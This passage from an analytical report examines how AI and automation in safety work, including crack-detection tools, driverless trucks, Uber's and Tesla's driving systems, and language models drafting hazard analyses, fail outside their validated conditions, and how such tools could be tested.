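*Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (Czeszumska, 2025) cites a human-factors report for the NRC that traced the flaws people miss to fatigue, distraction and a lack of independent review. Czeszumska, who works for EPRI, says the tool cuts the review of each tube from 90 minutes to 2. It is much easier to stay alert for 2 minutes than for 90, and the time saved could be used for a second, independent review.

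However, people may stop looking where the tool finds nothing. Psychologists call this "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. They have studied it mostly in time-critical work, so their results may not apply to an analyst who can go back over a recording.

Analysts at Ringhals at first examined all the data themselves because they did not trust the tool. EPRI Journal reports, as an informal observation, that within several days they were confident it wasn't missing anything, and that the utility relied on it from the start of the second outage. The blind trial had given them some reason for this confidence, but the days of double-checking may have added little, because if the lids contained few or no flaws, the analysts had mainly seen the tool handle sound metal correctly. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) uses "miscalibrated trust"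 for cases where people's trust in a system does not match how well it performs.

The harm from reduced attention depends on how good the tool is. The table is based on the assumptions that an inspector working alone finds 90% of cracks and that an inspector with the tool recognises every crack it flags. The last three columns show the share of all cracks found, depending on how many of the unflagged cracks the inspector still notices.

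| Cracks the tool flags | Inspector notices 90% of the rest | Inspector notices 50% of the rest | Nobody examines the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 80% | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 96% | 80% | 60% |

If a tool flags 99% of cracks, it hardly matters whether inspectors keep looking for cracks themselves. If drift reduces that to 60%, inspectors who have stopped looking do far worse than they would without the tool. They may also miss cracks that the tool flags, because EPRI expects most flags to be harmless, and an inspector who has dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss a real crack too.

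EPRI's field trial could not measure this effect because its analysts did not examine the unflagged data. A plant could measure it by inserting virtual flaws into recordings, using only flaws that the tool does not flag, and having inspectors examine the full recordings with and without the tool. About 20 flaws in each condition would usually be enough to reveal a fall in detection from 90% to 50%, while a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 in each. The plant should spread the flaws over several inspectors, since one inspector's results say little about how others would perform.

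Bye also worries that, over time, people whose work shifts from doing a task to monitoring it may lose the skill to step in, and that a new generation may never acquire it. Bye raises these as research questions, without data. In weld inspection, one precaution would be to have every analyst regularly review some tubes in full without the tool, which would also provide fresh comparisons for parallel running.

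### Hazards that leave no record

Service records are good evidence about events that somebody notices, such as false calls, breakdowns, overrides and delays, but poor evidence about missed hazards. A miss usually looks the same in the log as a case where there was nothing to find. For example, if the camera on the saw fails to detect a worker who then steps back unharmed, the log records an empty area and no incident.

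Suppose a person comes too close to the saw once a day, the camera misses 1% of these approaches, and one miss in 50 leads to an injury. The camera will miss someone three or four times a year, but injuries will be about 14 years apart on average. The chance of no injuries in the first five years is roughly 70%, and a manager could take that record as proof that the system works. To find the misses, the plant has to create its own records, for example by adding a second type of sensor that logs every approach, or by having someone walk up to the stationary saw every week.

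When two methods have independently examined the same welds, their lists also give a rough estimate of what both missed. Say that over several years the inspectors find 40 cracks, the tool finds 45, and 36 cracks are on both lists. The inspectors found 36 of the tool's 45, or 80%. If they find 80% of all cracks, their 40 must come from a total of about 50:

estimated total = 40 × 45 / 36 = 50

The two lists together contain 49 different cracks, so about one remains undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the same cracks are hard for both methods to detect. If there were ten more cracks too tight for ultrasound to show, all three counts would be the same.

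When a crack is found in a weld, engineers can also check the recording from the previous inspection to see whether the tool passed that weld, much as EPRI did with the flaws that inspectors had missed. These cases are valuable because they involve real cracks at an early stage, which are hard to manufacture. However, the sample is biased because it includes only cracks that someone eventually found, and some of the cracks may not have existed at the time of the earlier scan. To use these cases, the plant must keep the raw recordings, the tool's output and the exact model version from every inspection, including inspections where nothing was found.

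## Accident investigations: systems used outside the conditions they were proven for

When a missed hazard kills or injures someone, investigators may reconstruct the event second by second, while missed hazards that hurt nobody often leave no record. The investigators' reports show how people come to use a system outside the conditions it was validated for. The most detailed public investigations concern road vehicles. Industrial regulators have published shorter reports, several of them on driverless machines in Australian mines.

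### Driverless machines in mines

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision at an open-pit mine. A control-room operator directed an autonomous haul truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart in its path but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

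A system in the cart let its driver monitor the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe also found that the mine had poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. WorkSafe does not mention machine learning, and the causes it lists could have led to the same collision with conventional software.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which a communications trailer failed and two haul trucks stopped, as their protocol required. Operators went to recover the trucks manually, and both drove forward while the operators were trying to board. WorkSafe recommends that mines define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. A truck waiting for a signal can look the same as one that is switched off. Stopping is therefore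 safe only if the machine stays stopped, which is why the saw in the earlier example needs a person to restart it.

Other accounts give less detail about causes. In May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer and an excavator collided at the Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports that the impact trapped the excavator's driver, whom rescuers freed unhurt. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that, after a slow-speed collision between autonomous Fortescue trucks, Western Australia's regulator stressed that control-room operators must be competent and that someone must verify local conditions. None of these accounts attributes an accident to a learned model.

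### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, away from any pedestrian crossing. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table summarises this reconstruction from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

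| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted she would do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Travel along the next lane, or stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
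| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be fully in the car's path |

The software predicted movement from an object's earlier positions and from how that type of object usually moves. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still.

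The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could predict that such a person would cross the road only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with the woman in this collision. A simpler program that ignored object type and extrapolated from her last few positions would probably have predicted the collision earlier.

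The classifier was probably a learned model, but the rules about earlier positions and crossings look like ordinary design decisions that a reviewer could have read and questioned. Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes walked across the road away from crossings. It used motorised dummies to train its operators for this, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians on the road.

Uber's software would start only on routes that the company had mapped, and Uber excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow from its testing. The car was within all of these limits when it hit the pedestrian. The written operational design domain therefore included a common situation that the software could not reliably handle.

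At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert her. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

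By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, leaving the impact speed at 30 mph or more. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, quadrupled the build-up limit and allowed hard braking even when it could soften an impact but not prevent it.

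Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted an emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

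The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time.

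### Limits that nobody enforced

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, or at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. It automates only part of the driving, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, and told owners that Autopilot was designed for areas without cross traffic.

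The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on a road with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. The driver switched on Autopilot there, and 9.9 seconds later his car hit the side of a truck crossing in front of him. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died.

The crash closely resembled a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists as the first fatal US crash with partial automation in use. After Williston, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers add safeguards to stop drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for.

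Tesla told the NTSB that limits of this kind do not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. It also said that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. The NTSB countered that such systems can identify the type of road they are on, and that people are poor at monitoring automation. Tesla's argument depends on drivers staying attentive, so it would need evidence that they do.

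In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, assessed 106 crashes in detail. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions for which its manual warned of limitations, such as rain, ice or roads with side junctions. NHTSA added that misuse does not rule out a defect in the system, particularly if the misuse was foreseeable.

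The crack detector's functional scope excludes stainless steel, but an inspector who has to check a stainless-steel weld may try it anyway because it is familiar and at hand. A lock like the one on the probe's part number could prevent this if the software used the weld's identity tag to look up the material in the plant's records, and those records were right.

### Limits that users cannot perceive

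Drivers may not know how an automated system will respond to a junction they can see, or even which of its functions are on. When a driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autopilot stopped steering but could keep controlling the speed. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) counts 111 crashes in which drivers appear to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering this way before the car left the road.

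Tesla's driver-monitoring system checked drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which reveals little about where they are looking. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a driver whose car hit a stationary fire truck said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel while staying in contact with the wheel.

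NHTSA found the same pattern in a group of 16 crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with enough data, the cars had detected hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of those drivers had received no alert before the final minute, and four received none at all during that use of Autopilot. Drivers could easily have taken the lack of an alert to mean that everything was in order.

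NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 frontal collisions for which the agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible before the crash. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and for at least 10 seconds in 19. NHTSA concluded that the mismatch between what drivers expected and what the system could do had created a "critical safety gap".

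In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, a considerable change from its earlier position that the driver determines where the system can be used. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another to assess whether the remedy worked.

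The problem is not confined to Tesla, although NHTSA had described the company as an outlier among manufacturers. The NTSB examined deficiencies in Ford's partial automation in its investigations of two fatal crashes from early 2024, according to its list of investigations, as updated in April 2026. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page notes that no performance standards exist for such systems or for monitoring their drivers.

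A plant would repeat Tesla's mistake if it judged inspectors' attention by whether they clicked on every flagged image, since people can click without looking for cracks.

### Surroundings that changed

A system can also end up outside the conditions it was validated for without anyone using it differently. At the Western Australian mine, the new intersection changed the truck's routes before anyone had changed the road signs. In a March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the change was to a safety device separate from the car.

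Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into the paved wedge between a highway and an exit ramp. The NTSB attributes this to limitations in the software that processed the camera images. The lane markings nearby had faded, but the NTSB does not give them as a cause. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, did not react. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and he died of his injuries.

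A crushable cushion was supposed to protect cars from the barrier, but another car had wrecked it 11 days before the crash. The police had not reported the damage, and the state's road maintenance department took eight days to discover it. The NTSB concludes that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

The permitted miss rate for the crack detector is likewise based on having a working leak detector. The plant therefore needs a rule for when technicians switch the leak detector off for repairs, such as having inspectors examine every weld in full or lowering the pressure.

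### Trust built by earlier success

The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the evening of the crash, she looked down toward where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. Nothing happened, which may have made looking away seem safer than it was.

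Even if all 73 laps passed without an accident, they would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 25 laps, at 95% confidence. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had killed anyone, they would rule out only death rates above about 1 in 17,000 trips. That limit also assumes that the software and supervision stayed the same, but until autumn 2017 each car had carried a second operator, who recorded events on a laptop.

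After a tablet made the recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which it said allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB considers the tablet an improvement but points out that Uber had removed a safeguard, since a second person can notice a hazard and discourages the driver from using a phone. Trips with two operators were weak evidence about how safe the car would be with one.

Uber could have checked what its operators were doing, because cameras in the cars recorded them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But it usually reviewed the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had ever reviewed videos of this operator, who had received an award for her performance the previous quarter.

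The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting automation failures when those failures are rare. Making a tool more reliable can therefore weaken the supervision that its safety case relies on. If a plant's managers want to remove an independent check because the tool has performed well, they should ask whether that performance depended on the check.

### What an accident report can prove

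A good investigation can establish in detail what caused an accident. In Tempe, the NTSB had the software's classifications, the car's speed, a video of the operator and records from her phone, so it could show that several defences failed together and test some alternatives. Such findings are strong evidence that a particular failure is possible, which matters if a safety case rules it out.

Deciding which link counts as the main cause takes more judgement. In Tempe, the NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In Mountain View, it included both Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond in the probable cause. A developer who read only the probable cause for Tempe might conclude that the remedy was a better operator, and overlook that the software could not keep track of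 someone crossing the road.

It is also harder to prove that a repair would have worked in general. Uber ran a later version of its software on a simulation of the Tempe crash, and the software detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is a useful check, but the developers already knew what had happened, so, like a test on training data, it was not a blind trial. It provides little evidence about how the software would respond to other unusual pedestrians.

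Accident reports cannot show how often a system fails, because investigators start from the failures. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and grouped 467 of them into three recurring types. To calculate a crash rate, it would need to know how many such crashes there were in total and how far cars had travelled with Autopilot on. NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data make the true rate uncertain. Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or a similar device has deployed, and airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes reported to US police in 2021.

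A rate would not show whether the system makes people safer either. If a tool causes two accidents a year and prevents 20, investigators will write two reports, the same two they would write if it prevented none. To estimate how many accidents the tool prevents, someone has to compare accident counts at similar plants or on similar roads with and without it.

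## Surveys and tests of language models in safety work

The developers of the crack detector wrote down its functional scope before they trained it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes to a plant with no written scope. Its developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adjust it to answer questions, and it will try to answer almost any question. A safety engineer can use the same model to draft a risk assessment and an emergency procedure. As with Autopilot, the user decides where to use the tool and may choose a use that nobody has tested.

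### What firms report using

Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI in British industry for *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, funded the study and employs its authors. Of the examples, 150 came from an anonymous online survey, which HSE distributed mainly through LinkedIn from August to November 2024, and HSE staff supplied the rest. The survey had seven questions, mostly open-ended. One of them, "How do you ensure the AI systems you use are reliable and unbiased?", presupposes that respondents do ensure this.

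The researchers used software to sort the examples into four areas:

| Area | Share of examples | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments and procedures; finding trends in accident reports |
| Control of plant and equipment | 21.0% | Driverless quarry vehicles; stopping the bin lift on a refuse lorry when a worker is in danger |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | Cameras that check for protective equipment; detecting tired drivers |
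| Maintenance | 3.6% | Predicting equipment failures; inspecting images for damage |
| Other | 33.2% | No clear match |

These shares are rough. The software was right about 84% of the time on a sample of 100. When the researchers sorted the same examples into narrower types, drone inspections alone made up 6.1%, although they belong under maintenance. The largest narrower type was drafting safety documents, at 25.1%. Some firms also used language models to help with formal hazard studies.

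Respondents named risks including over-reliance, loss of skills, too many alerts, and systems that overlook or underestimate hazards. Their safeguards include human approval of critical outputs, testing before use, backup systems without AI, and independent reviews, though the independent reviewer was sometimes another part of the same company. One firm stated that GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with over 90% accuracy. Its database entry for assurance is "N/A". Its control measures were having managers check every document and keeping the model away from high-risk operations.

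The study is good evidence that firms use language models for safety documents, but it can't show how many do. The respondents chose to take part, and Chambers and colleagues say the sample is not representative. The researchers also discarded 47 entries, some of which only expressed negative opinions about AI. Nobody checked whether the firms applied the safeguards they described.

### Reports of harm

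In a survey released in October 2026, 20% of workers said they had seen an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-written safety document. The survey's sponsor, TRADESAFE, sells lockout equipment, which workers use to keep a machine disconnected from its energy sources while they work on it. According to Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, the company surveyed 514 US workers that September in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades.

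The most common adverse outcomes were near misses (11%), followed by minor injuries (7%), failed inspections (6%), damage to equipment or property (5%) and serious injuries (3%). These percentages add up to more than 20%, so some people reported more than one outcome. If the percentages refer to all 514 respondents, about 15 people reported a serious injury.

The survey relied on workers' perceptions, counting a case only if a worker saw the outcome, knew that AI had helped write the document, and believed that the error had contributed. Many workers don't know who or what wrote their procedures, so the survey may have missed some cases. It may also have counted others more than once, since several people can report the same accident. The larger problem is that the survey didn't ask the same questions about documents written by people, so it can't show whether AI made things worse. For example,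 36% said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement or a missing step, but documents written by people have such faults too.

Answers about review varied widely by role. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviews AI-drafted documents before use, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that 77% of safety professionals "do not report independent review". That is accurate, but some of the 77% may not have known whether the documents were reviewed.

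A survey of 135 safety leaders by the software company Evotix and the What Works Institute gives a more positive picture, probably because it asked only leaders. In the 59% of organisations that use AI outputs for safety decisions, 97% of leaders said that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Only 44% said that reviewers have explicit authority to disagree and record their disagreement. Review is a weak safeguard if reviewers aren't sure they are allowed to reject the output. Safety professionals seem aware of the danger of over-reliance, which 65% named as a key risk in a survey of 1,053 US professionals by the National Safety Council (2026) and the software supplier Wolters Kluwer Enablon.

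SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* describes a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026. Inspectors found that the company had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, and had failed to check them for accuracy and compliance. This is firmer evidence than a survey answer, but it concerns one drug manufacturer and doesn't show that anyone was hurt.

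Better data on engineers' use of AI may come from ThinkSHARP, a research project on how AI is changing mental work in critical infrastructure and process industries. In a March bulletin, HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete the project's anonymous survey by 17 April. The firm Emlyn Square runs the survey for HSE, with funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The project appears to have published no results by early November 2026.

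### Tests against expert hazard analysis

Researchers have compared models with experts because surveys can't show how good a model's safety analysis is. Much of this work concerns the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team of engineers goes through a plant's piping diagram one section at a time. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling-water pipe, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what protects against it. They record the answers in one or more rows of a worksheet.

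In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram and the same standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid in meaning.

The two results are compatible because sentences with similar wording can have very different meanings. "The valve fails open and the tank overflows" differs by one word from "the valve fails closed and the tank overflows". The second scenario may be physically impossible. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the reported range, between 6 and 13 of the 34 were usable, and an engineer would have had to find and remove the rest.

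The models also relied too much on procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check a gauge, where an engineer might fit a relief valve. Procedures fail when people are busy or absent, so a worksheet full of them can make a plant look better protected than it is.

None of these figures measures the share of real hazards that a model leaves out, which matters most for safety. The validity score measures only how much of a model's output was correct, so a model that listed three hazards correctly and omitted 30 would score 100%.

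Other studies have the same gap. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, generated about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At three minutes a row, an engineer would need ten hours to check them. They explain that industrial HAZOPs are scarce, so they compared different workflows with each other and asked experts for qualitative assessments. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used elaborate multi-step prompts to have a model analyse a portable water-production system, and likewise had system experts review the analysis.

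Results are similar for another method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed needed to be corrected by an expert. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* tested ChatGPT on an emergency-braking system and on software that manages electricity demand. It concludes that the model may be inadequate without human intervention but that, with a carefully designed process, it could outperform experts.

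Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sensor readings from 60 scenarios. When a single sensor exceeded its limit, the models were right at least 97.5% of the time. When several sensors were high but each was still below its limit, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning. Such a combination can be dangerous, for example when the temperature and pressure in a reactor both climb towards their limits because the reaction is running away.

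Iqbal describes the scores on these combined scenarios as near zero, although on one measure they ranged up to 0.592. Whether a warning is the right answer also depends on the process, so the result is only as reliable as the reference answers. By contrast, the models did well at detecting a single reading above its limit, but a plant doesn't need them for this because an ordinary alarm can already do it.

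Models may also recognise a hazard but rate it too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior cybersecurity professionals on 18 questions. The models' ratings broadly followed the same pattern as the experts' but were consistently lower. If a company acts only on risks above a fixed score, a model that ranks every risk correctly can still rate serious ones below that score. Cybersecurity is a neighbouring field, and the experts' ratings are also opinions, so the study shows more clearly that the models disagreed with the experts than that the models were wrong.

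### Why omissions escape reviewers

A typical lockout procedure for a hydraulic press might tell the worker to switch off the power, lock the switch, try the start button and begin work. Every sentence can be correct, but if the press has an accumulator, a vessel that stores hydraulic pressure after the power is off, the procedure can still kill someone because it doesn't tell the worker to release that pressure.

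A reviewer who checks each written step against the machine will find a false one, such as the wrong switch number. The missing step isn't there to check, so to notice it the reviewer has to think of the accumulator independently, which is much the same work as writing the procedure from scratch. According to slides from the safety office at Michigan Tech, the most dangerous drafts are 80% correct, confidently written and lacking the critical controls, and overstretched reviewers rely too much on good grammar and layout. The percentage is illustrative, but the description of the drafts fits the press.

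Siddique describes four ways in which an AI draft can make omissions worse:

- The draft's categories shape what the reviewer thinks of as a hazard.
- Checking what is there takes up time that the reviewer could spend looking for what isn't.
- Reviewers doubt a hazard that they found and the AI didn't.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the whole analysis.

Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking the draft, but this is not a measurement. The mechanisms are plausible because they draw on established research into how people use automation, but their strength among safety engineers is unknown.

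A simple calculation shows how strong they would have to be to do harm. If the draft contains a share *a* of the real hazards, and the reviewer adds a share *r* of those it omits, then:

share found = a + (1 − a) × r

Suppose a plant has 50 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 40 of them, and an AI draft lists 35. If the draft didn't affect the engineer's thinking, the engineer would add 12 of the 15 omitted hazards, for a total of 47. If the draft narrowed the engineer's search so that only 3 were added, the total would be 38, fewer than without the AI. The engineer has to find at least a third of the omitted hazards to match the 40 found alone.

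The order of work therefore matters a great deal. Siddique compares four arrangements, to which the table adds invented counts for the same plant.

| Arrangement | Hazards found, out of 50 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and the engineer reviews | 38 to 47 | The draft narrows the engineer's search |
| The engineer and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges their lists | 47 | Managers cut the engineer's time |
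| The engineer finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 47 | The engineer drops findings that the AI doesn't support |
| The engineer does all the analysis, and the AI formats it and cross-references the standards | 40 | Formatting gradually turns into analysis |

The totals of 47 depend on the AI and the engineer missing unrelated hazards. The hazards they miss probably overlap somewhat, since a hazard absent from the published literature may be unfamiliar to both.

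### The official warning

In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology (OT), CISA and its partner agencies state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their main reason is that a model can hallucinate, or make up a plausible but false answer, and an operator may then act on it. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it.

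According to the agencies, predictive models trained on plant data typically work close to the machinery, for example to detect early signs of a fault, while language models typically serve the business side, possibly using data exported from the plant. Where AI influences control, the agencies want people to be able to step in and the plant to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

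The warning is a judgement by security agencies and is not based on a test of language models. It also concerns decisions, so it is unclear whether it covers drafting. An engineer who asks a model for a list of hazards still makes the decisions. But if the list omits the accumulator and nobody notices, nobody decides what to do about it, and the effect on the worker is the same as if the model had made the decisions and left it out.

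### The case for using them anyway

These tests may understate what language models can do, partly because many of the tested models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have released several generations of better models since. One of the five models Iqbal tested, Llama 3.1 8B, was small even for its time. Simple prompts may also have weakened the results. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that asking for a list of hazards in one step doesn't suit safety engineering, because the output is often inconsistent and hard to trace. A structured process might get better results from the same model.

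Experts miss hazards too. Leveson's (2026) *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* points out that the emergency relief system at the Texas City refinery in the United States, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, did not address a possible large release of liquid. *AI in HAZOP*, by the consultancy SynergenOG, says that human HAZOP teams often overlook important scenarios, though it gives this as a reason for using AI in HAZOPs. If a model prompts a team to consider even one serious hazard that it would have missed, that may justify a lot of time spent reading unhelpful output. Models can also be cheap to run, at about a cent per worksheet for the least expensive one in Lee and colleagues' study.

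Human error also complicates the tests. When a model lists a hazard missing from the experts' worksheet, the hazard may not be real, or the experts may have overlooked it. Siddique notes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. A fair study would therefore have a second human team do the same HAZOP. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether 37% valid scenarios is far below what a competent team would achieve, though it seems very likely.

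These are good reasons to use a model for additional ideas after the engineers have made their own list, but weaker reasons to let it write the first draft. They don't justify skipping validation.

### General capability and specific tasks

As models improve, firms may argue that a model that passes professional exams and solves hard mathematics and programming problems must be good enough to draft a lockout procedure. Companies hire experienced process engineers on a similar basis, looking at their qualifications and past work and rarely running a blind trial.

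The analogy has some force, but it depends on related abilities occurring together. An engineer who can explain why a reactor overheats will almost certainly recognise the early signs on a set of gauges. Iqbal's models handled single limits almost perfectly but largely failed on combinations, which an engineer would consider part of the same job. Newer models may have closed this gap, but confirming that requires running the sensor test again, because a higher score in mathematics can't establish it.

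*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* comes closer to the actual work, testing models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. It finds that models are still far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. A model that passed would have shown general knowledge of laboratories, but it would still need to be told about conditions at a particular plant, such as an alarm that maintenance staff had bypassed the week before.

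Siddique goes further and argues that no benchmark can measure competence in safety analysis, because the right answer depends on the setting, experts legitimately disagree, and nobody can verify before an accident that a list of hazards is complete. Siddique is right about completeness but too pessimistic about testing. Nobody can prove that the crack detector finds every kind of flaw, but the nuclear industry still tests inspections on flaws it can specify. Engineers can do the same with hazards. Siddique's recommendation to validate the whole way of working, including the people, is sound and compatible with such tests.

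General capability is useful for deciding which model to test. High capability might also justify a somewhat more favourable prior in a Bayesian calculation, but the assessor would need evidence that models that score well on general tests make few omissions in this task.

### What a valid test would need

Testers need a functional scope before they can choose test cases. For example, a model might use the piping diagram and operating instructions of an ammonia refrigeration plant to suggest additional hazards to a HAZOP team that has already completed its own list. Testers could then measure how many serious hazards the model adds and how much time the team spends on useless suggestions. If the model instead wrote the first draft of the list, the main question would be how many hazards the final list still omits.

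Test cases should come from plants whose hazard studies and accident reports have never been published, because a famous accident or a textbook HAZOP may already be in the model's training data. Testers can also introduce hazards themselves, for instance by deleting a relief valve from a real diagram. They then know the right answer, as with virtual flaws in ultrasonic recordings, but the test covers only the kinds of hazard they thought to introduce.

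For the remaining hazards, at least two expert teams should work separately, then combine their lists with evidence from the plants' own incidents. Other experts should then judge every item that appears on only one list, without knowing whether a person or a model suggested it. This prevents the test from counting a real hazard as invented because only one list included it. Testers should report missed hazards separately from invented ones, and missed deadly hazards separately from other missed hazards.

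To show with 95% confidence that the model omits at most 5% of serious hazards, a test would need 59 independent hazards, and the model would have to find them all. Hazards from one diagram are not independent, since a model that misreads the diagram may miss many of them at once. Lee and colleagues used only one diagram, so their study provides little evidence about other plants, however many scenarios the models produced.

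To find out whether the model helps, testers should randomly assign teams to work with or without it, give every team the same amount of time, and compare the final lists. Each team needs enough cases to show whether its members become less thorough as they get used to the tool.

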